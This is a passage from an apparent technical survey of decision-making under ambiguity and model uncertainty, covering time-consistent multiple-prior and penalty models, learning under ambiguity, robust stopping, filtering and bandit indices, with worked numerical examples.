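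| Exposure $\sigma$ | Cost with drifts up to 0.2 | Cost with entropy penalty | Worst drift with entropy penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 | 0.02 | −0.04 |
| 10 | 2 | 2 | −0.4 |
| 100 | 20 | 200 | −4 |

Linear caution matters most for small exposures, where it can keep someone out of a market altogether. Suppose the reference model gives an asset an average gain of 0.1 a year per unit of exposure, and utility is linear. A person who fears drifts of up to 0.2 will neither hold the asset nor bet against it, because the worst case is a loss whatever the size of either position. With the entropy penalty, caution is quadratic in exposure, so it reduces the value of a small position by a negligible amount compared with the gain. It limits how much the person invests, but they always invest something, and the best exposure here is 2.5. Chen and Epstein suggest that ambiguity about foreign securities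 may help explain why investors hold so few of them.

The same contrast appears in asset prices. Chen and Epstein consider consumption that grows at a steady average rate with volatility $s$. They find that the growth rate relevant to utility is the average rate minus a risk term proportional to $s^2$ and an ambiguity term equal to $\kappa s$. With a volatility of 2 per cent, a relative risk aversion of 2 and $\kappa=0.1$, the risk term is 0.04 percentage points a year and the ambiguity term is 0.2 points.

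This may help with the equity premium puzzle. Shares have historically earned so much more than safe assets that standard models need implausibly high risk aversion to explain the difference. If part of the premium compensates investors for ambiguity, the required risk aversion is lower. Chen and Epstein acknowledge that a single pessimistic prior could produce the same prices. They reply that economists judge which levels of risk aversion are plausible from choices between lotteries with known odds, and an investor who is averse to ambiguity may behave quite differently in those choices than in the stock market.

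This argument is harder to make for an entropy penalty with one reference model, because the penalty acts like extra risk aversion and treats every source of uncertainty alike. In Chen and Epstein's model, by contrast, $W$ can have two components with separate bounds on their drifts. Setting one bound to zero makes that component purely risky, like a draw from Ellsberg's urn with known contents, while the other remains ambiguous.

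### When models disagree about volatility

The problem is harder when the size of the fluctuations is uncertain as well as their direction, because an observer can recover volatility from the path itself. If you split a year into ever shorter periods and add up the squared changes, the sum approaches the squared volatility. A model with a volatility of 10 therefore gives zero probability to every path that a model with a volatility of 20 could produce.

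None of these models can then serve as a reference for all the others, and likelihood ratios can't be used to convert one into another. Epstein and Ji (2011), in *Ambiguous Volatility, Possibility and Utility in Continuous Time*, describe this as ambiguity about which scenarios are possible. Their decision-maker's priors need not assign zero probability to the same events.

Peng's G-expectation handles the case where the variance per year can be anything between $a_*$ and $a^*$ at each instant. For a loss $f$ that depends on the final position, the worst expected loss $u(t,x)$ from position $x$, with $t$ years left, solves

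$$\partial_tu=\max_{a\in[a_*,a^*]}\frac a2\,\partial_x^2u,\qquad u(0,x)=f(x).$$

The worst-case variance is the highest allowed where $u$ curves upward and the lowest allowed where it curves downward. If the payoff is proportional to the final position, $u$ has no curvature, so uncertainty about volatility does not change the worst-case value, although uncertainty about the drift would.

An option does have curvature. Suppose an option pays the rise in a share's price over the year, or nothing if the price falls. If the interest rate is zero and price changes follow Brownian motion, the option is worth about 4 when the share's volatility is 10 and about 8 when it is 20. When volatility is known, the seller can reproduce the payoff by trading the share, which fixes the option's price. Epstein and Ji (2013), in *Ambiguous volatility and asset pricing in continuous time*, show that perfect hedging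 is no longer possible when volatility is ambiguous, so hedging arguments give only an interval of possible prices. If the volatility can be anywhere from 10 to 20, the interval runs from about 4 to 8. To predict a single price, Epstein and Ji have to add assumptions about investors' preferences and market equilibrium.

Criens and Kupper (2025), in *Representation Theorems for Convex Expectations and Semigroups on Path Space*, bring uncertainty about drift, volatility and jumps into one theory that needs no reference model. They work with upper expectations of losses and match three kinds of object:

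- a penalty for every model at every date and history, with a version of the additive condition to make the penalties agree across time;
- a time-consistent convex expectation, which is the highest expected loss minus penalty;
- a convex semigroup, a family of valuation rules $S_t$ for looking $t$ years ahead that satisfy $S_{t+s}=S_tS_s$, so that valuing over two years in one go gives the same result as valuing over one year twice.

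Each suitable penalty function gives a time-consistent expectation, and every time-consistent expectation that meets the continuity conditions comes from a penalty function. Each expectation whose rule does not depend on the calendar date also corresponds to exactly one semigroup. A modeller can therefore assign running costs to drifts and volatilities, as in a control problem, and the resulting expectation will be time-consistent.

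Criens and Kupper also show that, when no jump is expected in advance at any particular date, the values of payoffs that depend on finitely many dates determine the whole expectation. This result needs the continuity conditions. Suppose one model set allows only variances of 1 and 2 a year, with switching between them, and another allows any variance from 1 to 2. Rapid switching can approximate any variance in between, so both sets give the same value to every continuous payoff. But a loss of 1 that occurs only if the variance is 1.5 throughout the year has an upper expectation of zero under the first set and 1 under the second.

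### An entropy budget for the whole plan

In their early work on robust control, Hansen and Sargent started from one reference model that they did not fully trust. In one version, the decision-maker considers every model whose total relative entropy from the reference is at most $r$, and chooses the plan with the best worst case. Because the bound applies only to the total, a model can depart from the reference at any time and after any event, but a larger departure in one place leaves less room for departures elsewhere.

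For the exposure $\sigma W_T$, the worst model spreads the budget evenly over time and lowers the expectation by $\sigma\sqrt{2rT}$. With $r=0.02$, an exposure of 10 and a horizon of one year, the worst drift is −0.2 and the expectation falls by 2. This reduction grows with the square root of the horizon, whereas under a limit on the drift at each instant it grows in proportion to the horizon. The budget therefore gives a much less cautious evaluation over a long period. It also keeps the worst model about equally hard to detect whatever the horizon, which is a good reason for a statistician to prefer it.

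If the decision-maker starts again halfway through the year with a full budget of 0.02, the rest of the year costs about 1.41 instead of the 1 in the initial calculation. Hansen and Sargent avoid this discrepancy by carrying forward only the entropy that remains under the worst model for the chosen plan. In this example, half of the budget is left, so the cost is 1 and the decision-maker keeps to the plan.

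Epstein and Schneider point out that this rule gives only a weak form of time consistency. It covers comparisons between the chosen plan and its alternatives, but the ranking of two alternatives can still reverse over time. The remaining budget also depends on the whole plan, including branches that did not occur, so the rule violates consequentialism.

Suppose a fair coin decides your exposure for the coming year. In the first version, your exposure is 10 after either result. In the second, it is 10 after heads and 30 after tails, and you also receive a sure payment of about 3.6 after tails so that Nature has no reason to change the coin's odds. The budget is 0.02 in both versions. Your exposure after heads is the same in both, but the worst drift is −0.2 in the first version and only about −0.09 in the second, because Nature has reserved most of the budget for tails. You are therefore less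 cautious after heads in the second version because you would have had more at stake after tails.

Epstein and Schneider give the example of a saver who faces one of two sets of prices. The prices differ only in an event that does not occur, and the saver ends the first period with the same wealth under either set of prices. The two situations are identical from then on, yet the saver chooses a different consumption plan in each.

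The fact that the decision maker sticks to the chosen plan does not justify the budget rule. As Epstein and Schneider observe, an ordinary Bayesian who used the worst-case model as a single prior would carry out the same plan. The reason for using many models must come from behaviour in other settings, such as Ellsberg's urns, or from a direct concern that the model is wrong. So it matters how the theory handles choices outside that plan, and the budget rule handles them worse than a rectangular set does.

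### Structured models and misspecification

Hansen and Sargent (2022), in *Structured ambiguity and model misspecification*, separate two concerns that the entropy budget had combined. The first is ambiguity, where the decision-maker does not know how to weigh several structured models, each with few parameters and some economic reasoning behind it. The second is misspecification, where the decision-maker suspects that every structured model is wrong in some way that is hard to specify. Hansen and Sargent represent misspecification with unstructured models, which only have to be statistically close to a structured one.

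In their example, a slow-moving factor affects consumption growth. The structured models differ in how strongly the factor affects growth and how quickly it fades, and these parameters may vary over time within a fixed region. An unstructured model might include a nonlinear effect that nobody has written down.

Hansen and Sargent build the structured set as Chen and Epstein do, with a separate restriction at each instant. They limit how fast relative entropy can grow, because a limit on total relative entropy would not give a rectangular set. The limit can depend on the current state of the economy, because a mistake about a coefficient matters more when the factor is far from its average.

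Hansen and Sargent show that if we add the unstructured models and take the rectangular hull, as Epstein and Schneider recommend, the hull contains almost anything. With a single reference model and an entropy budget of 0.02, a model can have a drift of −100 for about two minutes if it has no drift at any other time. Those two minutes can fall at any point in the year, so pasting such models together gives a drift of −100 all year. Even larger drifts are possible over shorter intervals, so the worst-case value of any exposure $\sigma W_T$ is minus infinity.

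The same thing can happen in a tree with only two periods. Nature can make an unlikely message almost impossible while using little of the entropy budget. Any change to the probabilities after that message, however extreme, then adds almost nothing to total entropy. With a budget of 0.05, the hull therefore places no limit on the entropy of the conditional model after any message whose reference probability is below about 4.9 per cent.

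This is a strong answer to Epstein and Schneider, who could not think of any intuitive choice that the hull of an entropy ball would rule out. In continuous time, the hull rules out accepting any position with a constant exposure to $W$, however large the accompanying sure payment.

Hansen and Sargent's more general objection concerns admissibility. A plan is admissible if no other plan does at least as well under every structured model and better under at least one. When maxmin uses the decision-maker's original set of priors, and the order of maximising and minimising does not matter, the chosen plan is also the best one for some prior in that set. Hansen and Sargent conclude that it is admissible. They also want to check whether the worst-case prior is reasonable, a test that the statistician I. J. Good proposed in 1952.

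The hull can fail on both counts because its worst-case prior may be one the decision-maker never considered possible. In Ceron and Vergopoulos's urn, for example, someone who uses the hull would take one cent over a bet with known even odds, even though the bet is better under every model they consider possible. The two goals are compatible if the structured set is already rectangular or if the hull leads to the same plan. Hansen and Sargent see no way to satisfy both within maxmin once the decision-maker worries about misspecification within an entropy ball.

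They therefore keep the rectangular set for structured models and use a penalty for the rest. Nature chooses any structured drift at no cost and can then depart from it by paying in proportion to relative entropy. With structured drifts of up to $\kappa$ in size, the driver is the sum of the two earlier ones:

$$g(z)=\kappa|z|+\frac{z^2}{2w}.$$

For the exposure of 10 in the table, the annual cost is $2+2=4$. These are dynamic variational preferences, so they are time-consistent for all plans, and Epstein and Schneider's objection about branches that did not occur no longer applies. The linear part also allows Ellsberg's choices, because $\kappa$ can be zero for some sources of uncertainty and positive for others.

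The penalty also guarantees that any model at least as close to the structured set as the worst model gives an expected utility at least as high. In the table, where the reference is the only structured model, the worst drift for an exposure of 10 is −0.4 and the mean payoff is −4. The worst model's relative entropy is 0.08, so every model within that distance of the reference gives a mean payoff of at least −4. A user can judge a weight of 25 by considering whether 0.08 is a reasonable range of models to worry about.

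Hansen and Sargent's argument rules out the hull of an entropy ball, but not every rectangular set. Epstein and Schneider had also suggested measuring entropy separately at each step, which limits the drift at each instant and causes no explosion. The remaining choice is between limiting the drift, which gives linear caution, and penalizing it, which gives quadratic caution.

The penalty approach also guarantees admissibility only in a weaker sense. Hansen and Sargent compare plans under each structured model after subtracting the penalty for misspecification. A decision-maker whose only structured model is the reference may turn down an exposure of 100 that comes with a sure payment of 150, because the penalty is 200, even though accepting it has a higher expected payoff under that model.

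## Learning from data while staying time consistent

People can learn from data only if something stays the same from one observation to the next. If a coin's bias or a drug's effect changed arbitrarily every time, we could learn nothing about future results from past ones. Time consistency makes learning harder because it allows the one-step model to change at every point in the tree.

Suppose a coin has a heads probability of either 0.8 or 0.2, and the decision-maker thinks the chance that it is the 0.8 coin is between 0.4 and 0.6. A bet pays 100 if the first two tosses match. Both coins give a match with probability 0.68, so the bet is worth 68 under every prior. After a first head, the chance of a second head is between about 0.64 and 0.71, and the chance of a second tail after a first tail has the same range. Working backward therefore gives a value of only about 64, because it takes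 the worst case after each first toss, using the lowest prior weight on the 0.8 coin after a head and the highest after a tail.

Pasting makes the bet worth 64 from the start, but the decision-maker still learns. When there have been three more heads than tails, the chance of heads on the next toss is between 0.786 and 0.794, whichever prior is used. A modeller can therefore let the one-step models depend on past data and still get a time-consistent valuation, but has to choose how they depend on it.

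### Lasting features and changing ones

Epstein and Schneider (2007), in *Learning Under Ambiguity*, separate what a person can hope to learn from what they cannot. Their model has four parts:

- a set of parameters $\theta$, which describe features that stay the same in every period;
- a set $\mathcal M_0$ of priors over the parameters;
- a set $\mathcal L$ of likelihoods, each of which gives the probability of an observation for every value of $\theta$;
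- a cutoff $\eta$ between 0 and 1 for a likelihood-ratio test.

The person has a set of likelihoods, any of which may apply in any period, whereas an ordinary Bayesian has one prior and one likelihood. The set represents factors that change in ways the person does not understand well enough to theorise about.

After observing $s_1,\dots,s_t$, the person looks back and considers different theories of the data. A theory consists of a prior $\mu_0$ and a sequence of likelihoods $\ell_1,\dots,\ell_t$, one for each past period. The person keeps a theory if it gives the data at least $\eta$ times the probability that the best theory gives them:

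$$\int\prod_{j=1}^{t}\ell_j(s_j\mid\theta)\,d\mu_0(\theta)\;\ge\;\eta\,\max_{\tilde\mu_0,\,\tilde\ell_1,\dots,\tilde\ell_t}\int\prod_{j=1}^{t}\tilde\ell_j(s_j\mid\theta)\,d\tilde\mu_0(\theta).$$

Bayes' rule then turns each surviving theory into a posterior over the parameters. Call the set of these posteriors $\mathcal M_t$. The one-step models combine every such posterior with every likelihood:

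$$\mathcal P_t=\Big\{\int\ell(\cdot\mid\theta)\,d\mu_t(\theta)\;:\;\mu_t\in\mathcal M_t,\ \ell\in\mathcal L\Big\}.$$

The data can rule out some accounts of which likelihoods applied to past observations, but every likelihood remains possible for the next one. The person also repeats the test from scratch after each observation, so a theory that fails today can pass later if new data favour it.

The test is compatible with the theorem that time consistency requires prior-by-prior updating, which never discards a prior that gave the data positive probability. The test only determines which one-step models belong at each point in the tree. The person knows the test in advance, pastes the one-step models together and updates the resulting set prior by prior.

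In a special case, each prior puts all its weight on one parameter value and there is only one likelihood. The person then keeps every value that a standard likelihood-ratio test would not reject. A cutoff of about 0.15 corresponds to the usual 5 per cent significance level in large samples.

### Three urns

Epstein and Schneider motivate the model with three scenarios. Each urn holds five balls, black or white. A fair coin toss that the person cannot see fixes the colour of one of them, the "coin ball". The scenarios differ in the other four:

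- In the first scenario, two are black and two are white.
- In the second, the person knows only that there is at least one of each colour. The urn never changes, and the person returns each ball after drawing it.
- In the third, the person has the same information, but a new administrator replaces the four balls before every draw without knowing what happened earlier. The coin ball keeps its colour throughout.

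The table shows the lowest expected payoff from a bet of 100 on black for a person who allows for every possible composition and uses a cutoff of at most 3/7. With such a cutoff, one draw rules nothing out.

| Scenario | Before any draw | After one black ball | After a very long sample with 60% black |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known composition | 50 | 52 | 60 |
| Unknown but fixed | 30 | 33.3 | 60 |
| Unknown and changing | 30 | 31.4 | 40 |

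Before any draw, the second and third scenarios are identical. A black draw then raises the value of the bet more in the second, because the next draw is from the same balls. In the third, the worst case can have three black balls among the first urn's four other balls, which makes the draw weak evidence about the coin ball. It can then have only one black ball among the next urn's four.

In the second scenario, the person eventually learns the whole composition, and the ambiguity disappears. Massimo Marinacci obtained this result in 2002 for models with a single likelihood. In the third scenario, a majority of black draws eventually convinces the person that the coin ball is black, but the person learns nothing about the other four balls. The chance of black on the next draw stays between 0.4 and 0.8 however long the person watches.

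Epstein and Schneider prove a general version of this result. If the frequencies in the data converge and one parameter value explains them best, then under mild conditions on the priors all the surviving posteriors concentrate on that value. The remaining ambiguity comes from the set of likelihoods and stays constant. The test is essential because a frequency of 60 per cent black could also arise if the coin ball were white and three of the other balls in every urn were black. Without the test, the person would never discard this explanation.

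In small samples, data can also increase ambiguity. The third scenario starts with no ambiguity about the coin ball, since the toss was fair. After five draws, three of them black, a person with a cutoff of 0.1 puts the probability that the coin ball is black between 0.4 and 0.8. With a cutoff of 0.001, the range keeps widening until about the twentieth draw if the proportion of black stays the same, because a longer sample allows more interpretations. A surprising draw after a run of one colour also widens the range.

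Epstein and Schneider apply the model to an investor with logarithmic utility who doesn't know the average return on shares. In the continuous-time limit, a Bayesian investor buys the same amount for a given estimate, whether that estimate is based on one year of data or fifty. Under ambiguity, the investor considers a range around the estimate, whose width is inversely proportional to the square root of the sample length. With annual volatility of 19 per cent and a 5 per cent test, the range extends about 12 percentage points either side of the estimate after 10 years and about 4 points after 79 years. An investor who stays out of the market at first may therefore enter later, even if the estimate has not changed.

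The model has no axioms of its own. For Bayesians, a theorem of Bruno de Finetti shows which beliefs about sequences amount to learning about a fixed parameter, and Epstein and Schneider acknowledge that they have no counterpart for their model. They defend it as a plausible description of how people think in complicated environments. The modeller also has to decide in advance which features stay the same and which change, and that choice determines whether the value in the last column of the table is 60 or 40.

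### When watching is costly

So far the data have arrived free of charge and on a fixed schedule. Epstein and Ji let the decision-maker choose how long to watch a signal before acting, at a constant cost per unit of time. The signal is

$$Z_t=\theta t+\sigma B_t,$$

where $\theta$ is an unknown constant, $\sigma$ is the size of the noise and $B$ is a Brownian motion.

Given a prior $\mu$, the best estimate of $\theta$ at time $t$ is its posterior mean $\hat\theta^{\mu}_t$. To someone who sees only the signal, $Z$ behaves like a process whose drift is that estimate. A set of priors therefore produces a set of possible drifts at every instant,

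$$\{\hat\theta^{\mu}_t/\sigma:\mu\in\mathcal M_0\},$$

measured in units of the noise. This takes the place of the fixed interval in κ-ignorance. The set moves and usually narrows as evidence accumulates, and Nature may pick a different member at each instant, so the valuation is time-consistent.

Epstein and Ji first apply this to Ellsberg's two urns. The known urn is half red. In the other, the proportion of red is either $\tfrac12+b$ or $\tfrac12-b$, and the probability of the higher proportion is between $(1-\varepsilon)/2$ and $(1+\varepsilon)/2$. A person can watch a signal whose drift is $b$ or $-b$, then bet on either colour from either urn.

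Suppose the prize is 100, $b$ is 1/8, $\sigma$ is 1 and watching costs 1 per unit of time. If $\varepsilon$ is 0.04, the person watches for about 0.6 units of time on average. If it is 0.05, they bet on the known urn without watching. That bet is worth 50, only slightly more than the 49.4 from the unknown urn. The person watches only if $\varepsilon$ is below about 0.049, and just below that cutoff, more ambiguity makes them watch for longer.

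Two effects together cause this jump. First, with more ambiguity, the person needs stronger evidence before betting on the unknown urn, so a short look is useless. Second, strong evidence is less likely under the worst model. Whenever the signal leans toward red, the worst model is based on the prior that gives most weight to a bias toward blue, and the reverse when it leans toward blue. The person therefore expects the evidence to build up slowly and may decide that gathering it is not worthwhile.

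With the numbers in this example, even a Bayesian who thought the two biases equally likely would value the chance to watch at only about 0.6. If watching costs a tenth as much, the cutoff rises from 0.049 to about 0.43, and it approaches 1 as the cost approaches zero. Ambiguity can thus discourage someone from paying for evidence, but in this model it never makes them refuse free evidence. Epstein and Ji allow the cost to include mental effort, which might explain why some people in experiments ignore chances to learn that cost no money.

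A person who starts watching never ends up betting on the known urn. They are certain that the bias is either $b$ or $-b$, so they treat a signal near zero as noise rather than evidence of a balanced urn, and it leaves their beliefs almost exactly where they began. If stopping were right at that point, it would have been right at the start. Epstein and Ji expect this result to fail if the priors also allow for no bias, because a long run of signals near zero would then be informative.

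### Deciding when to stop a test

The same method applies when a statistician must decide whether the drift is zero or a given positive number $\beta$. A Bayesian keeps sampling until the posterior probability of $\beta$ leaves a fixed interval. If both kinds of error are equally serious, the interval could run from 0.1 to 0.9.

The robust tester accepts $\beta$ once the lowest posterior probability of $\beta$ in the set reaches an upper threshold, and accepts zero once the highest falls to a lower threshold. Epstein and Ji prove that, with equal error costs, these thresholds are closer together than the Bayesian's. For a Bayesian upper threshold of 0.9 and prior probabilities from 0.4 to 0.6, the robust upper threshold is about 0.885. The thresholds are closer because the robust tester fears that further data will be uninformative and so gives less weight to the benefits of waiting, whereas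 each Bayesian trusts a single forecast of the signal.

Epstein and Ji draw two conclusions about "compatible" Bayesians, those whose priors belong to the tester's set. The first, that the robust tester should stop and accept a hypothesis if all of these Bayesians would, is sound. The second, that the robust tester may stop even if all of them would continue, does not follow when error costs are equal, which is the only case where Epstein and Ji prove the ranking of the thresholds. When the lowest posterior probability in the example reaches 0.885, the highest is already about 0.945, so the Bayesian who was most inclined toward $\beta$ has stopped too. The same happens in other cases with equal costs, because the gap between the highest and lowest posteriors, measured in log odds, always exceeds the gap between the two thresholds.

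Their formulas support the weaker claim that the robust tester may stop while the most sceptical compatible Bayesian would continue. That is enough for the main practical lesson, which is that an analyst who keeps sampling until every prior in the set recommends stopping will sample too long.

Time consistency may also protect against sampling to reach a conclusion chosen in advance. A statistician who uses a fixed significance level can do this by sampling until the data happen to cross it. The law of iterated expectations protects Bayesians from this. Epstein and Ji suspect that its nonlinear counterpart also protects their tester, but they do not prove it.

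### Confidence regions inside the recursion

Engineers have reached a similar construction from the side of control theory. Tomasz Bielecki, Igor Cialenco and co-authors developed adaptive robust control for a controller who faces an unknown parameter and receives data while acting. At each date the controller calculates a confidence region for the parameter from the data so far, then guards against the worst value in that region for the next step. In payoff terms the recursion is

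$$V_t(x,\hat\theta)=\max_a\ \min_{\theta\in\Theta_t(\hat\theta)}E_\theta\big[V_{t+1}(x',\hat\theta')\big],$$

where $x$ is the current situation, $\hat\theta$ is the current estimate, $\Theta_t(\hat\theta)$ is the confidence region around it, $a$ is the action and the primes mark next period's values.

The estimate has to be part of the state because the region depends on it. It must also be updatable from its old value and the new observation alone. The controller then accounts in advance for the region moving and shrinking, whereas ordinary robust control keeps the initial region forever and ordinary adaptive control treats the latest estimate as correct.

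This is close to the special case of Epstein and Schneider's model with one likelihood and priors that each put probability one on a single parameter value. It has the same weakness, which is that it allows a new value from the region at every step even though the parameter is fixed. For example, suppose a coin with an unknown but constant bias has come up heads in exactly half of its tosses so far, and a bet pays 100 if the next two tosses match. The probability of a match is at least 1/2 for any constant bias, so the bet should be worth at least 50. The table gives the bet's backward value computed with ordinary 95 per cent confidence intervals.

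| Tosses so far | Lowest chance of heads after one more head | Backward value of the bet |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.31 | 31 |
| 200 | 0.43 | 43 |
| 2,000 | 0.48 | 48 |

The loss is severe when there is little data, but it decreases as the region shrinks. Adaptive robust control is therefore most attractive when data accumulate quickly relative to the length of the plan.

### Uncertain filters

In many problems the unknown quantity changes over time and is never visible. An economist may want to know whether the economy is in a boom or a slump and see only noisy statistics. Filtering is the standard solution. Let $p_{t-1}$ list the probabilities of the hidden states after the previous observation. The filter multiplies it by a matrix $A$ of transition probabilities to predict the current state. It then multiplies each entry by the likelihood of the new observation $Y_t$ in that state and rescales:

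$$p_t\ \propto\ C(Y_t)\,A\,p_{t-1}.$$

The diagonal matrix $C(Y_t)$ contains the likelihoods. The filter works only if the user knows $A$ and $C$, which in practice are estimates.

Cohen's uncertain filter replaces the single list $p_t$ with a penalty $\kappa_t(p)$ on every possible list. To find today's penalty on $p$, the filter takes every combination of model and earlier list that would have led to $p$ given the latest observation, adds the earlier list's penalty to any penalty on the model for the latest step, and keeps the lowest total. If the model's parameters are fixed, the filter must keep a separate penalty for each combination of list and parameter value, which quickly requires a lot of computation. If the parameters can change freely between periods, it only needs a penalty on each list.

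The coin with a heads probability of 0.8 or 0.2 is the simplest case, because its hidden state never changes. Each head multiplies the odds of the 0.8 coin by four, and each tail divides them by four. If observations change only the lists and not the plausibility of the theories behind them, the penalty shifts along the log-odds scale without changing shape. Someone who starts with no penalty on any probability strictly between 0 and 1 will therefore still have none after a thousand heads, even though each prior has been updated. Cohen's alternative also penalizes theories that fit the data badly, much as Epstein and Schneider's test discards them.

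An uncertain filter describes only the present, so planning also needs a valuation of the future. Cohen builds one by working backward with one-step valuations that use the current penalties. The result is time-consistent but oddly cautious. It counts some penalties twice, once for the uncertainty that will remain tomorrow and once for today's uncertainty about tomorrow's uncertainty. It also lets a fixed parameter take a different worst value at each step, as adaptive robust control does. A controller can still use dynamic programming, but the state variable is a whole penalty function.

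### Choosing what to observe

All these methods take as given what the decision-maker will observe. But a doctor choosing between treatments learns only about the ones they use, so the filtration depends on their decisions. The standard model of this problem is the multi-armed bandit, a row of slot machines with unknown odds. The player can try one machine at a time and wants to find a good one without wasting too many plays on bad ones.

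John Gittins and David Jones solved the classical version in the 1970s for independent machines and a discounted total. They gave each machine a number, now called the Gittins index, that depends only on that machine's own history. The best strategy is always to play the machine with the best index, so one very large problem reduces to a small one for each machine.

Cohen and Treetanthiploet (2021), in *Gittins' theorem under uncertainty*, extend the index to a player with many models. They work with costs, so a low index is good. Let $h(t)$ be the cost of a machine's $t$-th play, $\beta$ the discount factor and $\mathcal Q$ the set of models for that machine. Before the first play the index is

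$$\gamma=\inf_{\tau}\ \sup_{Q\in\mathcal Q}\ \frac{E_Q\big[\sum_{t=1}^{\tau}\beta^t h(t)\big]}{E_Q\big[\sum_{t=1}^{\tau}\beta^t\big]}.$$

The player chooses a stopping rule $\tau$ to minimize the average discounted cost per play, and Nature chooses the model to maximize it. The index is also the smallest payment per play that would persuade the player to try the machine.

Felipe Caro and Aparupa Das Gupta had already proposed an index of this kind for machines with finitely many states. It is optimal for choosing between one uncertain machine and a constant alternative. But Cohen and Treetanthiploet explain that it does not solve the time-consistent recursion for the whole problem when there are several uncertain machines, because in that recursion Nature can choose a model for one machine in response to the states of the others.

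For example, suppose one play of machine A reveals what it will pay from then on. This is 60 or 30 with equal probability under the first model, and 48 for certain under the second. If machine B pays 20, the player will always stay with A, so the first model is worse because it averages 45 rather than 48. If B pays 50, the player can switch whenever A pays less. The first model then gives an average of 55 and the second only 50, so the second is worse. No index based on A alone can account for the fact that which model is worse depends on what B pays.

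Cohen and Treetanthiploet avoid the problem by requiring Nature to choose each machine's model independently of the others. Each machine's valuation is time-consistent over its own plays, but the joint valuation of all the machines is not. Suppose you must pay 100 if the results of two machines match. The first machine could have any odds, and the second is a fair coin. Nature has to choose the first machine's odds without seeing the coin, so the worst expected cost is 50. If you see the coin first and then value the rest afresh, the worst case after either result is a certain match, so the value computed backward is 100.

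Since the usual standard of optimality relies on time consistency, they replace it with a weaker one, which they call C-optimality. The player receives compensation for each play, with the amount fixed one play ahead. A strategy is C-optimal if there is a compensation scheme that meets three conditions: the strategy exactly breaks even in the worst case, no other strategy does better than break even with its own compensation, and the total compensation up to any date is lowest for the strategy in question. Playing the machine with the lowest index is C-optimal.

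1. For a single machine, pay the player the index. When the machine gets worse and its index rises above its previous peak, raise the payment to match. The player then breaks even in the worst case and always has a reason to continue.
2. Because the future of each machine is always attractive at these payments, delaying it cannot help. Nature therefore has a model for each machine under which no way of mixing the machines does appreciably better than break even.
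3. The index strategy leaves a machine only when its index reaches a new peak, at a point where the plays so far break even. The whole strategy therefore breaks even too.
4. By always choosing the lowest index, the strategy takes the smallest payments first. With discounting, this keeps the total as low as possible.

If the joint valuation were time-consistent, C-optimality would roughly mean that the strategy is best for someone who also receives the compensation. That strategy may not be best without the compensation, because under ambiguity extra income can change the ranking of strategies, which it never does for an ordinary average. Suppose the expected cost of one option is between 40 and 50, that of another is between 20 and 55, and the two are independent. The first has the better worst case. But if the player also receives half the sum of the two costs, the worst net cost is 15 for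 the first option and 7.5 for the second. Cohen and Treetanthiploet also leave open when a C-optimal strategy is unique.

Cohen and Treetanthiploet's numerical example uses machines that cost 1 or 0 per play with an unknown probability. As in adaptive robust control, the one-step models come from an interval that the player updates with the data, and a confidence level determines its width. The chance to learn lowers the index relative to the estimated cost, since a poorly known machine may turn out to be cheap, while ambiguity aversion raises it. With a discount factor of 0.9999, the learning effect is stronger when the interval is narrow, and ambiguity aversion is stronger at a 95 per cent confidence level. At 80 per cent, the player is optimistic about machines that look good and pessimistic about those that look bad. Cohen and Treetanthiploet compare this to the distorted probabilities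 that psychologists find in choices under risk.

They also ran 1,000 simulations, each with 10,000 plays on 50 machines after ten free trials of each machine. They measured regret, the extra expected cost compared with always playing the best machine. With the same discount factor, moderate caution lowered typical regret and made it less variable, but too much caution made the player settle early on a poor machine. A popular rule that judges each machine by the optimistic end of its confidence interval did badly because it was still exploring heavily after 10,000 plays. That rule is close to the best possible in the very long run, so the comparison depends on the horizon. It also depends on choosing the right confidence level, which the theory leaves to the user.

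## Letting the data set the penalty and giving up time consistency

Adaptive robust control and Cohen's time-consistent filter both allow a parameter to take a new worst value at every step, even though the parameter is fixed. Cohen's data-driven nonlinear expectation avoids this by giving up time consistency. Each model keeps the same parameters throughout, and its penalty depends on how badly it fits the data.

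### Two coins with the same estimate

Suppose one coin has landed heads in 2 of 3 tosses and another in 2,000 of 3,000, and you have to bet on the next toss of one of them. The estimated probability of heads is 2/3 for both, so someone who treats the estimate as the truth is indifferent between the coins. Cohen considers this indifference contrary to experience.

A Bayesian who puts a prior on the bias has the same difficulty, because the expected loss on a single toss depends only on the posterior mean $m$ and not on the posterior's spread. Considering the variance of the loss doesn't help, because for a loss of 1 on heads it is $m(1-m)$, which also depends only on $m$. Cohen explains in the 2016 preprint that a single probability describes one toss completely, so the description can't also include how precise the estimate is.

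The preprint concludes that a valuation should also depend on how well other models fit the data. One simple way is to calculate a confidence interval for the bias and use the worst value in it. Cohen finds this sensible but ad hoc, and less natural when there are several parameters. The preprint adds that a Bayesian version seems to count the uncertainty twice, since the posterior mean already reflects it.

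A committed Bayesian could object to Cohen's method on the same grounds. The two coins are in effect Ellsberg's two urns, with a long record of tosses in place of a known composition, so the example will mostly persuade people who already think ambiguity aversion is reasonable.

### The likelihood penalty

Cohen values losses, so a cautious person uses the upper expectation. Let $\mathcal Q$ be the set of models under consideration and $L(Q\mid x)$ the likelihood of the data $x$ under model $Q$. The penalty starts from the log-likelihood shortfall, which measures how much worse $Q$ fits than the best model:

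$$\alpha_x(Q)=\sup_{\tilde Q\in\mathcal Q}\log L(\tilde Q\mid x)-\log L(Q\mid x).$$

The value of a loss $\xi$ is then

$$\overline{\mathcal E}_x(\xi)=\sup_{Q\in\mathcal Q}\Big\{E_Q[\xi]-\Big(\frac{\alpha_x(Q)}{k}\Big)^{\gamma}\Big\}.$$

The number $k>0$ measures aversion to uncertainty. The exponent $\gamma$ ranges from 1 to infinity. With $\gamma=1$, the penalty is proportional to the shortfall. With $\gamma=\infty$, it is zero for a shortfall of up to $k$ and infinite beyond that, which leaves an ordinary set of priors. The set contains every model under which the data are at least $e^{-k}$ times as probable as under the best model. Statisticians call the range of expected values over this set a likelihood interval.

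For a coin with a proportion $\hat p$ of heads in $N$ tosses, the shortfall of a heads probability $q$ is

$$\alpha(q)=N\Big(\hat p\log\frac{\hat p}{q}+(1-\hat p)\log\frac{1-\hat p}{1-q}\Big)\approx\frac{N(q-\hat p)^2}{2\hat p(1-\hat p)}.$$

The approximation holds for large samples. Cohen's introduction omits the 2 in the denominator, but a later remark in the published version includes it. For 2 heads in 3 tosses and $k=1$, the ends of the interval solve $q^2(1-q)=\tfrac{4}{27}e^{-1}$. The table uses the exact formula with $k=1$.

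| | 2 heads in 3 tosses | 2,000 heads in 3,000 tosses |
|---|---|---|
| Estimated probability of heads | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| Likelihood interval | 0.27 to 0.94 | 0.65 to 0.68 |
| Value of a loss of 1 on heads, $\gamma=\infty$ | 0.94 | 0.68 |
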